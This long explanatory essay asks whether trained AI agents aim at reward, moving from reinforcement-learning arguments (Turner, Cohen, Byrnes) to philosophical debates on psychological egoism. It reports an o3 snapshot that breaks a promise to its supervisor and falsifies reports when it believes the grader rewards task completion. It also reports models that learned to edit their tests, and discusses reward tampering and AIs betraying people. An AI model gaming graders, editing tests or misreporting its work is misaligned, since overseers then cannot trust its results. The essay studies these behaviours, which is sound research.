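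Suppose the delivery robot can leave a parcel on the doorstep or by the gate. Both logits are 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to choose the doorstep and earns a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each adjustment, the algorithm makes two changes:

doorstep logit: 0.1 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.05

gate logit: −0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = −0.05

The new probability of the doorstep is e^0.05 / (e^0.05 + e^−0.05), or about 52.5%.

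The reward appears in this calculation only as a multiplier. The robot's network never receives it as an input, and the update works whether or not the network represents reward. The update would also have been the same if the gate were worth 100 points, because the robot didn't try it.

An action that the robot never tries therefore gets no reinforcement of its own, but its probability can still change. Here the gate became less likely because the doorstep was rewarded. If the doorstep had earned −1, the gate's probability would have risen to 52.5%, regardless of the reward for choosing it. In a large neural network, many actions also depend on the same weights, so rewarding one action can make similar untried ones more likely.

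Over many attempts, training does select for reward among the things the agent tries. If the robot tries both places and the gate is worth 100, the robot will soon learn to choose the gate. But suppose that pointing the camera at a picture of a parcel would also earn 100 points, and the robot has only a one in a billion chance of doing this in any one run. In a million practice runs, there is about a one in a thousand chance that it happens. If it does, the basic formula raises its probability from one in a billion to about one third in a single step. (Practical algorithms usually limit how far one update can move a policy.) What the robot learns about tampering can therefore depend on whether it ever happened to tamper during practice.

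### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay starts from the same point, that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. In most training, those computations are about the task. In Turner's example, a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. The robot had just recognized trash and moved toward the can, so the reward makes it better at both and more inclined to do them.

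Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates to its own network. Seizing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, but nothing in its training has given it a reason to want that. It even has a reason to stay away, because a robot that cares about putting trash away can foresee that a button-pressing version of itself would leave the trash where it is.

Turner also considers mathematical guarantees that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. These guarantees hold only if the agent explores very widely. If they applied to real learners, Turner remarks, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually compel you to travel there and take it. People can avoid the drug because they never try it, and a robot that tried every possible action once would soon destroy itself.

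The essay's argument covers only model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust what an agent tends to do without giving it a separate model that predicts the consequences of its actions. Turner expected similar conclusions for some model-based systems, but accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition, would seize its reward. Turner suggested that the important factor is how much of a system's computation consists of searching through options when it makes a choice, and also allowed that agents might come to care about reward to some lesser degree.

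Turner later withdrew one of the supporting arguments. According to this argument, reward could become an agent's main goal only if training reinforced thoughts about reward before other values had formed, and an agent at that stage wouldn't yet know what reward was. People, for example, care about their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Given the concession in Turner's 2025 note, the argument fails for language models, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AIs obsessed with it, before their reinforcement learning begins.

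Cohen has two replies to Turner. The first is that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than any person could unless it tries to. The second answers Turner's counterexample of evolution. Cohen attributes people's lack of interest in genetic fitness to evolution being slow and learning only from real lives. For example, sperm banks are too recent for evolution to have made men eager to use them. A reinforcement learning system with a good model of the world could imagine sperm banks before they existed and train on the imagined cases. This is plausible for a training process that imagines such cases, but they must include cases where getting reward and doing the task require different actions.

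Cohen also thinks that part of the dispute is verbal. Others would say that a chess program just wants to win. Cohen says that it believes reward comes from winning, and treats these as the same claim. The two seem equivalent as long as nothing could change the program's belief, but new evidence about where reward comes from should change that belief and need not change a desire to win. For example, Cohen's robot starts collecting pictures after it is shown that a picture of a parcel earns full marks.

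### Planners that search for high reward

Some systems do look for reward when they choose actions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches through possible continuations of the game. At each step of the search, it adds an estimate of how well each move will turn out to a bonus that encourages exploration, then follows the move with the highest total. The estimate comes partly from a neural network and partly from playing simulated games to the end, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. It is therefore reasonable to say that AlphaGo aims at predicted reward.

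The reward that AlphaGo predicts is a win in a simulated game of Go. Its model of the world contains only Go positions, so it cannot represent a plan to alter its own score. A planner that aims at reward will consider tampering with the reward only if its model includes the machinery that issues it.

Even then, whether a planner wants high reward signals depends on how it scores its plans. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a model in which the reward at one time depends on what the agent believes at that time and on the reward function it has inferred at a possibly different time. An agent that uses its current reward function to score what it expects to believe later gains nothing by rewriting that function, because the current version scores the plan to rewrite it. It also gains nothing from a sheet of paper in front of the camera, provided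 it knows the paper is there. Such an agent maximizes a reward function without wanting to receive high reward signals.

The pseudonymous writer gwern raises a different objection, that model-free training can itself produce a planner. Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0, and occasionally the rewards swap. A simple network that receives no input and only outputs a choice can be trained on this machine, and it learns to pull the left lever. After a swap, it keeps pulling the left lever until further training slowly reverses the habit. This network fits Turner's description.

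Suppose we train a network with memory on the same task by the same method, and let it see its past rewards. When the levers swap, it pulls the wrong one a few times, perhaps five, and then switches without any change to its weights. It has in effect learned to estimate the chance that a swap has happened and to choose the lever that probably gives a reward. The network behaves as if it had a model of the levers and swaps, even though the training algorithm contains no such model.

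This shows that we can't tell from the label "model-free" what a trained network aims at. The two networks differ in that the second receives its rewards as input and needs them to do well, like Cohen's video game player. Within the lever task, the second network does choose for the sake of reward. That doesn't settle whether it would also tamper with the mechanism that delivers the reward, since pulling the right lever was the only way it ever had to get any.

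### Byrnes on callous agents

Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of brain-like AI, agrees with Turner that agents will mostly not want the reward signal itself, but he still expects them to be dangerous. He made this argument in 2025 in response to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, who had predicted a new generation of AI agents that learn mainly from their own experience.

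Byrnes is writing about *actor-critic* agents, in which the actor picks actions and the critic is a learned estimate of how good a situation or plan is. The critic is trained on reward, but it has to evaluate a plan before any reward arrives, so its estimate can differ from the reward. For example, many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug. In Byrnes's terms, the brain's reward function would rate the drug highly, but the person decides based on learned values, which rate taking it as a bad idea. If the person did try the drug, the reward would change those values, and the person would want more.

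An agent trained on reward tends to want noticeable things in the world that came just before reward. If a red button on the wall triggers the reward, a capable agent will probably want someone to press the button, and may take control of it. It won't necessarily want to break open the wall and short-circuit the wire behind it, even if it knows the wire is there.

A commenter objected that this works only if the agent's intelligence falls in a narrow range. A very stupid agent would be content with videos of the button, a smarter one would insist on the real button, and a slightly smarter one still would notice the wire. Byrnes replied that an agent which keeps learning finds out that the videos bring no reward and loses interest in them. But it hasn't tried the wire, so it judges the plan to short-circuit it by its present values, and by those values the plan would ruin what it cares about.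 Byrnes accepts that an agent which tried the wire once would probably get hooked.

To explain why this agent would be callous, Byrnes imagines seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts learns that the queue leads to ice cream and that Ahmed wants some, but it acts on these facts only if they bear on something it already wants. Most people also feel some desire to fit in and some concern for Ahmed, which Byrnes attributes to the reward function that evolution built into the human brain. An AI without anything comparable would understand people well but treat them as means or obstacles. It would cooperate with them only until betraying them served its goals better.

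Silver and Sutton suggest building the reward from measurements of the world and using feedback from users to decide how much each measurement counts. Byrnes replies that choosing among a hundred measurements doesn't help if every combination rewards something terrible. For example, an agent that earns reward for a user's physical fitness might do best by forcing the user to exercise. Developers usually notice such problems and fix the reward, but Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can foresee the fix and plan around it.

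Byrnes exempts today's language models from much of this. They first learn to predict human text, which gives them human habits of speech and conduct without their needing a desire to imitate anyone, so a language model's friendly behaviour is some evidence that it is really friendly. The exemption weakens as reinforcement learning accounts for more of what a model does.

This argument assumes that nothing in the reward function or the training makes the agent care about people's welfare for its own sake. That is an assumption about particular designs. The argument doesn't require the agent to aim at reward, and Byrnes says it makes no difference whether the AI thinks about the reward signal. He thinks a reward function that avoids the problem probably exists, since some very capable people are also kind, but that nobody yet knows how to write it.

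### Measuring whether models follow the grader

These arguments predict different behaviour, and researchers can now test some of the predictions on language models. A model that cares about the task and a model that cares about its score act alike as long as good work earns the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what models believe. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the automated process that scores its output, and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

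The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader favours one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The documents described only what the grader and the users liked and never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models had no example to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each style appeared.

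The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model might not believe it, or might recognize a test and do whatever it thinks the testers want to see. They made the grader's preference conflict with someone else's because, in early trials, models that learned about one party's preference often concluded that the others shared it. A model that switched styles might therefore have been trying to please users.

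The main measure compares the two copies. If a style appears in a share R₁ of answers when the grader favours it and users oppose it, and in a share R₂ when the preferences are reversed, then

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference. The logarithms make results comparable between styles that are already common and those that are rare.

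To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training and note that the original model already favoured the grader.

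They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. For each snapshot, they trained 36 separate copies to cover three coding styles, six pairings of authorities and both directions of preference. The fourth authority was European Union law, included as a comparison because it should have little influence on coding. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of users, leadership and EU law grew during training. The gaps between those other three changed comparatively little, so the model was learning something about graders in particular and not just becoming more responsive to authority in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

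A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then found that it couldn't finish its task without the tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other set reverses these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
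|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The formula above gives a gap of about 0.7 for the early snapshot and 4.2 for the late one. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports. So the late snapshot's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought honesty would score well. In one transcript the researchers picked as an illustration, the model recalls that leadership treats lying as a serious failure, reasons that the grader runs tests, makes the promise and plans to break it.

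The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks with a flawed reward. The models were rewarded whenever their solutions passed the tests, and they learned to edit the tests, which is a form of *reward hacking*, or getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend. On short Python tasks with a choice between two ways of building lists, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version that had learned to hack. For another open-weight model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents did not mention editing tests. Learning only to edit tests should not change how a model builds lists, so the training seems to have produced a broader tendency to satisfy graders.

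The evidence for a rise during training comes from only a single run of one family of models. The tasks were mostly short, and the extra training may have changed more than the beliefs it targeted. The models also didn't always recall the documents while working, so a small gap could mean either that a model didn't recall the grader's criteria or that the criteria didn't influence its behavior.

Other observations that Højmark and colleagues collect support the same conclusion. Anthropic tested for signs of grader awareness inside Claude Opus 4.8 and found them in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which shows that the representation was helping the model to score well.

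### Wanting reward or gaming the task

These findings may not refute Turner, who argues in a later essay that "reward hacking" covers two different things. In *specification gaming*, an AI finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as writing the expected test answers directly into its code. In *reward optimization*, it tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function. The 2022 essay was about reward optimization, and Turner maintains that nearly all the reward hacking observed so far is specification gaming. In an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude step by step toward editing its own reward function, the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

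Turner also warns against taking a model's written reasoning at face value. A model that writes about getting a higher reward might want reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. It might also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitating how AIs talk in its training text.

The experiments by Højmark and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty because they measure what a model does after its beliefs change. They show more than specification gaming in Turner's sense. A model can write test answers into its code out of habit, without any idea of a grader. But the late o3 snapshot changed its behavior based on what it believed the grader wanted, even when it believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The best explanation for its behavior on these tasks is that it was aiming for the grader's approval, and the comparison between early and late snapshots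 suggests that reinforcement learning strengthened this aim.

The experiments don't show that the model values reward as an end in itself. Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers a model that wants the grader's approval either as an end or as a way to avoid modification or gain influence later. The main tests also didn't offer a choice between finishing the task and receiving reward without finishing it, which is the choice Turner uses to define a reward optimizer, and the o3 snapshot that broke its promise was finishing the task.

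Turner has said it would count as a refutation if a system, after standard reinforcement learning, chose reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time across varied situations and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The o3 result doesn't meet this standard because it concerns obedience to a grader, not an attempt to control one.

The results also don't show a single-quantity maximizer. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that varies with the setting, so a model might think about graders when it writes code but rely on other habits in conversation. These models give considerable weight to the grader's preferences, sometimes at the expense of honesty, and reinforcement learning can increase that weight. Cohen's argument, however, requires an agent that puts reward above everything else and plans for it over the long term.

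## The philosophical case against psychological egoism

Felt satisfaction came into writing on AI alignment mostly as a goal that people might give a machine. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) quotes two warnings against telling a very powerful AI to make people as happy as possible, which might seem safe if happiness is all that anyone ultimately wants. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote in *The New Yorker* that an all-powerful computer with this goal might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser, in an FAQ for MIRI, wrote that a superintelligence might rewire people's brains so that they are happiest sitting in jars, because this could be easier than building a world that pleases them as they are.

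But if pleasure were the only thing anyone ultimately wanted, the people in the jars would have everything they wanted. The warnings work because most readers believe that people want other things too. *Psychological hedonism* holds instead that every ultimate desire is for one's own pleasure or relief from pain. It is the best-known form of *psychological egoism*, the claim that every ultimate desire is for one's own good.

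### Should an AI maximize happiness?

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky recalls hearing the futurist Greg Stock predict that pills would soon replace the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and might be more fun than research, but resolved never to take them. He wants the discovery to be real and someone to enjoy it. He accepts that feelings matter, and sees no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures nobody will ever see.

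Yudkowsky's main argument is that all values reduce to happiness only if no other result of our choices matters for its own sake. Happiness may result from most of what we choose, and may even be the most important result, without being the only one that matters in this way. If he gets a headache while writing and takes ibuprofen, he wants the relief for itself, but he may also want it because it lets him finish the essay.

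Muehlhauser's *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* (2011) answers both the claim that people act only for pleasure and the proposal to make a superintelligence safe by having it maximize pleasure. It relies on a thought experiment about a pleasure machine and on evidence that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. A commenter on the essay spelled out the argument that both writers seem to be attacking:

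1. People ultimately want only pleasure.
2. A well-designed AI should maximize whatever people ultimately want.
3. Therefore, a well-designed AI should maximize pleasure.

The two essays argue against the first premise. The second also needs scrutiny, because if psychological hedonism were true, each person would ultimately want only their *own* pleasure, and nobody would ultimately want an AI to maximize everyone's. Someone could also reach the conclusion without the first premise, by believing that pleasure is the only thing worth having, whatever people want.

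This argument is about what developers should build, and it doesn't establish what an AI would want. The AI that puts people in jars pursues human happiness because its programmers gave it that goal, and it need not feel anything to do so. To conclude that an AI will seek its own satisfaction, we would also have to assume that it can feel satisfaction and that its motives work the way hedonists think ours do.

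Some critics doubted that an intelligent machine would pursue happiness so literally. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that learned to recognize happiness from pictures of smiling people and filled the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, replied that an AI able to control the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would have no motive to abandon its goal just because its programmers had meant something else.

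Loosemore sides with Hibbard. He argues that the stories assume an AI that calculates expected utility from explicit goals and can't treat its programmers' protests as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. He expects a system that satisfies many weak constraints at once to do better, and he thinks human minds work this way. Hibbard's point about intelligence isn't decisive, because an AI could know exactly what its programmers meant and still not care. But Loosemore is right that the single explicit goal is an assumption about the AI's design and doesn't follow from its intelligence.

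### Satisfaction as a by-product

Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, traces much of the appeal of egoism to bad arguments. One of them has a single premise:

1. Every voluntary action comes from the agent's own desires.
2. Therefore, people always seek something for themselves.

The premise that every voluntary action comes from the agent's own desire is true because of what "voluntary" means, so no fact about human psychology can follow from it. Whether a desire is selfish depends on what it is a desire for, not on whose desire it is.

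Another argument starts from an observation:

1. People usually feel satisfied when they get what they want.
2. Therefore, what they always want is satisfaction.

Feinberg says the premise is only roughly true, since getting what we wanted often gives us no pleasure. But the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premise had no exceptions. He borrows William James's example of an ocean liner, which burns coal throughout an Atlantic crossing, though nobody thinks burning coal is the purpose of the voyage. Likewise, the delivery robot drains its battery on every trip, but that isn't the purpose of the trip.

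These objections remove two reasons for believing in egoism, but they don't show that it is false. Feinberg also considers the egoist's argument that people often deceive themselves about their motives. He thinks it commits no fallacy but provides too little evidence for a claim about every human action.

### Butler's argument

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, tried to turn the link between desire and pleasure against the egoist. We enjoy eating food more than swallowing a stone, he argued, because we already have an appetite for food. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

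1. People sometimes get pleasure from helping others.
2. In some of these cases, they would get no pleasure unless they already wanted the thing that produced it.
3. So people sometimes want something other than their own good.
4. Therefore, psychological egoism is false.

Feinberg applies this to a story about Abraham Lincoln. Lincoln was telling another passenger in a coach that all good deeds are selfish when they passed a sow whose piglets were drowning in a slough. He stopped the coach, pulled the piglets out, and said he had done it for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that if Lincoln had cared nothing for the pigs, rescuing them would not have given him any peace of mind.

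The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson found a gap between steps 3 and 4. Egoists agree that people want food and want to help others, but they think that people want these things as means. The whole sequence could be:

desire for pleasure → desire for food → eating → pleasure

Lincoln may have wanted to save the piglets only because he knew that the sow's cries would bother him all day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) suggests another egoistic motive: someone who enjoys helping may want the power of being the one who helps. To rule out such motives, Butler would need the premise that pleasure sometimes depends on an *ultimate* desire for something else, but an egoist has no reason to grant that. His argument therefore does more to show that pleasure is no evidence for egoism than to show that egoism is false.

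Two more of Feinberg's arguments have a similar weakness. In one, he claims that nobody can state the view that people want only satisfaction. Satisfaction is the satisfaction of desires, so the view has to say what those desires are for, and its only answer is satisfaction, which raises the same question again, forever. This regress is a problem for a person who has no other desires, but an egoist who wants food as a means to satisfaction can end it by answering "for food".

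Feinberg also imagines a man, Jones, who is bored by science, art, sport, nature and other people, and who cares only about being happy. Jones will be miserable. Since some people are happy, Feinberg concludes that they must care about things other than happiness for their own sake. The argument is plausible as advice on how to live, but as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, egoism is a claim about what people want, and people could want only their own good even if wanting it made them unhappy. Feinberg would have to show that happy people's other interests aren't just very effective means to happiness.

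### Two soldiers and a grenade

Suppose a soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. An egoist might say the soldier did it to avoid the guilt of doing nothing. This could be true of some soldiers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no reason to think it is true of all of them. A soldier who would feel guilty may already care about doing what is right, not only about how he will feel.

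The egoist can fall back on a more general argument:

1. Everyone does what they most want to do.
2. To do what you most want is to pursue your own interest.
3. Therefore, everyone always pursues their own interest.

The second premise is true if "your own interest" means getting whatever you prefer, including what you prefer for other people. But then the conclusion would be true no matter what anyone did. Suppose a second soldier saves himself by pushing someone else onto the grenade. Both soldiers did what they most wanted, so on this version of egoism they are equally selfish. A theory that can't distinguish them tells us nothing about selfishness. (Sen had the same complaint about economists who define a person's interests so that every choice serves them.)

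Careful egoists can say exactly what would refute their view, so Feinberg is unfair to them when he suspects that egoists in general would never let anything count as evidence against egoism. A single ultimate desire for something other than one's own good would refute it, and that desire need not be kind. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a madman who wants chimpanzees to hold a tea party in a cathedral. The madman might arrange for this in his will, and so be dead before it took place. People also ruin themselves to hurt their enemies, and Butler regretted that such people weren't more selfish.

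The philosopher Gregory Kavka's *predominant egoism* avoids these counterexamples. On this view, people act unselfishly only rarely, and mostly when the sacrifice is small and the benefit to others is large, or when they are helping friends, family or a favourite cause. This may well be true, but because it allows such exceptions, it does not imply that one kind of good explains everything people do.

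### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether you would plug into a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. Muehlhauser's version of the machine gives you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life. Its operators then launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light, so that nobody can ever interfere. The argument is:

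1. If people ultimately wanted only their own pleasure, they would accept the offer.
2. Most people say they would refuse it.
3. Therefore, most people ultimately want something besides their own pleasure.

Both premises are open to doubt. A commenter on Muehlhauser's essay thinks that what people say they would do is nearly worthless as evidence. Some people already find games such as *World of Warcraft* very hard to leave, and the commenter expects that most people would enter a real experience machine. People may also refuse because they don't believe that a machine could keep such a promise. A hedonist could add that people find the idea of entering the machine horrible and refuse in order to relieve that immediate discomfort, even if it means giving up more pleasure later.

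A different reply is that people may refuse the offer because they are attached to the status quo. Reversing the offer tests this. You learn that your whole life so far has taken place inside a machine, and someone offers to wake you up to a real life you know nothing about. If you refused the original offer because you value contact with reality, you should be eager to leave. If you would rather stay, your first refusal may have had more to do with keeping the life you know.

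This reply weakens the claim that people value reality for its own sake, but it doesn't fully rescue hedonism. Someone who turns down far greater pleasure to keep a familiar life may want that life, and the people in it, for more than the pleasure they bring. The hedonist has to treat this attachment to the familiar as a mistake in pursuing pleasure, which is possible because people often fail to do what best serves their aims. The experience machine is therefore some evidence against hedonism, but it can't show whether a refusal comes from another ultimate desire or from a bias.

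### Did evolution make parents hedonists?

Sober and Wilson wanted evidence that didn't depend on intuitions about imaginary machines. In *Unto Others* (1998), they asked how natural selection would have motivated human parents to look after their children. It could have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, perhaps alongside a desire for pleasure. Or it could have made parents care only about pleasure and pain, but feel good when their children do well and bad when they don't. Their argument is:

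1. *Availability.* Both designs were equally available to our ancestors, because both use the same machinery of beliefs and desires.
2. *Energy cost.* Both cost about the same to run. As Garson (2016) puts it in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, thinking about you eating ice cream takes no more effort than thinking about me eating ice cream.
3. *Reliability.* A design that includes an ultimate desire for the child's welfare produces care more reliably.
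4. Natural selection tends to favour the more reliable of two designs that are otherwise equal.
5. Therefore, human parents probably have an ultimate desire for their children's welfare.

Nearly all the controversy is about reliability. A purely hedonistic parent will help a child only if believing the child is in trouble causes distress, the distress is strong enough to outweigh other pains and pleasures, and the parent believes that helping will relieve it. Sober and Wilson add that a parent with both hedonistic and altruistic motives can still be moved to help if one of them fails.

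Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, is not persuaded by most of this. Running from danger also depends on a feeling, since the belief that a tiger is ahead makes us afraid, and the fear makes us run. Natural selection could have produced a direct desire to run from tigers, but it produced fear instead, which works well enough. Backups take resources to build and maintain, and people survive with one heart and one liver.

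Stich takes the problem about belief more seriously. A hedonistic parent helps because of a belief such as "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad". If experience taught the parent that helping brings no relief, or someone argued them out of the belief, they would lose their reason to help. An ultimate desire for the child's welfare doesn't depend on any such belief.

Stich answers that evidence may be unable to change the belief. Psychologists and linguists have proposed several belief-like states of this kind, which he calls *sub-doxastic*. According to Noam Chomsky and his followers, for example, people speak by following grammatical rules that they cannot observe in themselves. A speaker can hold completely wrong opinions about those rules and still speak as before. If a parent's assumption that helping brings relief is equally resistant to evidence, the hedonistic parent will help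 as reliably as the altruistic one. Stich concludes only that the evolutionary argument can't rule out that parents are hedonists.

Garson replies that Stich has narrowed the gap in reliability but not closed it. Stich's parent needs an ultimate desire for pleasure, a fixed belief that helping brings pleasure, and an instrumental desire to help. Sober and Wilson's parent needs only an ultimate desire to help. Stich's account therefore has more parts that can fail. For example, a mutation might prevent the fixed belief from forming. Even small differences in reliability can matter over many generations.

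But a design with more points of failure may still produce more care than a direct but weak desire, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Suppose that each of the three parts in Stich's design works in 99.9% of parents. If failures are independent, all three work in about 99.7% of parents. The simpler design is more reliable if its single desire also works in 99.9% of parents, but less reliable if that desire is strong enough to overcome hunger and exhaustion in only 99%. Nobody has measured these rates, so Sober and Wilson's argument is only slight evidence against hedonism. Experiments on helping, such as those of the psychologist Daniel Batson, test people's motives more directly.

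### Two kinds of hedonism

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that nature had put mankind under two masters, pain and pleasure. Garson points out that this could mean two things. The usual reading is *inferential hedonism*, that people ultimately want only pleasure and want everything else because they believe it will bring pleasure. The other is *reinforcement hedonism*, that people may ultimately want many things, including the welfare of others, but each of these desires lasts only because it is associated with pleasure.

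Suppose you want a friend to recover from an illness. If inferential hedonism is true, you want this because you have concluded that the recovery will make you feel good. If reinforcement hedonism is true, you may want the recovery for your friend's sake, without any thought of your own feelings, but the desire would soon disappear if it never gave you any pleasure.

The pleasure need not come from getting what you want. Garson imagines a monk who desires sex all his life and never has it. Reinforcement hedonism can explain why the desire lasts if the monk enjoys thinking about sex. It also allows for a person who wants revenge and enjoys imagining it but expects the real thing to be unpleasant. Inferential hedonism can't easily explain such a desire.

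Garson finds support in the work of the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson. In one experiment, a rat drank sugar water, and several hours later the experimenters made the rat nauseous. When the rat next had the chance, it still went after the sugar water. It lost interest only after it tasted the water again and immediately felt sick. The nausea changed how much the rat valued sugar water, but the rat had been pursuing the sugar water itself, not a pleasant feeling.

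Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could also explain this result by saying that the rat expected pleasure from the sugar water and then corrected its mistake. He therefore relies partly on independent arguments against inferential hedonism, especially Sober and Wilson's, so his case can be no stronger than those arguments.

He also admits that he can't rule out other ways of reinforcing desires. In drug addiction, for example, craving can persist long after the pleasure has faded. If the same signal in the brain caused both pleasure and reinforcement, pleasure would be a side effect and reinforcement hedonism would be false. A safer claim is that pleasure is only one of the things that sustain desires.

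Even so, the distinction shows that a desire can depend on rewards without being a means to them. In 1964 the philosopher Michael Slote argued from the behaviourist psychology of the time that unselfish desires die out once they stop bringing rewards such as food, and are therefore only means to selfish ends. But reinforcement hedonism also predicts that they would die out, and it allows them to be ultimate while they last. We also can't infer a desire's aim from its origin. A child may learn to be kind because kindness earns praise, and grow into an adult who is kind for other people's sake.

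To tell the two kinds of hedonism apart, an experimenter would have to separate what people believe about pleasure from the pleasure itself. Suppose we could convince someone that helping will no longer feel good, without changing how it feels. If inferential hedonism is true, the desire to help should vanish at once, but under reinforcement hedonism it can continue.

### From people to trained machines

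Trivial egoism and Garson's two kinds of hedonism correspond to the three senses of "maximizes":

| View about people | Sense of "maximizes" | Explanation of Lincoln's rescue | Counterpart for an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial egoism | Description | He did what he most wanted | Its choices fit some utility function |
| Reinforcement hedonism | Selection | He cared about the piglets, and such concern had lasted because it was pleasant | Training strengthened the motives that earned reward |
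| Inferential hedonism | Aim | He saved the piglets as a means to peace of mind | It does its tasks as a means to reward |

The match is only approximate, because none of these views strictly requires anyone to maximize. An egoist can allow that people are weak-willed and often settle for less than they could get. But arguments about people and about AIs can go wrong in the same way, by taking evidence for the claim in one row of the table as evidence for the claim in another.

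The logical objections apply unchanged to machines. A model may have earned reward every time it finished a task, but this no more shows that it wants reward than the coal an ocean liner burns on every voyage shows that it sails in order to burn coal. Turner relies on a similar point to argue against treating reward as the goal. Sober and Wilson's reply to Butler also applies, and it weakens the case for reassurance. Evidence that a model wants to finish its task doesn't show that it wants this for its own sake, since it might want to finish the task in order to get reward.

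Højmark and colleagues ran a counterpart to the test that separates belief from pleasure. This kind of test is much easier to run on a model than on a person, because researchers can give different beliefs to copies of the same model.

Reinforcement hedonism applies less well to AI models. A person feels pleasure and pain throughout life, so a desire that stops being pleasant might fade. If developers stop adjusting a model's weights after training, as with the delivery robot, the end of reward can't weaken its motives in this way.

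Sober and Wilson's premises concern human parents, ancestral mutations and the energy that a brain uses, so their conclusion doesn't apply to AI. Their question still makes sense for AI, where it becomes whether training produces a direct desire to do the task or a desire for reward together with beliefs about how to get it. The direct desire has fewer parts, which may favour it when the task is always the same. But if the task keeps changing, as in Cohen's example of unfamiliar video games, the desire for reward and its accompanying beliefs might be more reliable.

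The experience machine has no obvious use here either. Philosophers use it to ask conscious people whether they want anything besides pleasant experiences, and we can't learn from their answers whether an AI has experiences or what it would want if it did. An AI also doesn't need feelings to be dangerous. The paperclip maximizer takes no pleasure in paperclips, so refuting hedonism doesn't make it any less possible.

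Someone who rejects hedonism might still be a single-quantity maximizer, because a maximizer can care about several things. Yudkowsky lists art, science, love, freedom and friendship among the things he values for themselves, and says none of them reduces to any other. But he treats this as a separate question from whether different kinds of happiness fit on a common scale.

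## Experiments on whether people seek only their own satisfaction

Helping a person in trouble usually benefits that person and makes the helper feel better. Watching more cases like this won't tell us which of the two results the helper wanted. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, use an office story to explain how to find out. Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive to Frank, who has money. She may like him, or she may want him to take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets. If she invites John instead of Frank, Frank knows that she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

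The tickets let Suzie go to the concert without Frank, just as blue doors let an experimenter test whether an agent in a maze was looking for doors or for red things. Daniel Batson and his colleagues have spent about four decades using this method to study why people help. Their *empathy-altruism hypothesis* is that feeling sympathy, compassion or tenderness for someone in need produces an ultimate desire to relieve that person's need. They call these feelings empathy and distinguish them from personal distress, which is feeling upset, alarmed or anxious oneself. An egoist can agree that people who feel more empathy help more, so the dispute is about why they do.

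### Taking Elaine's place

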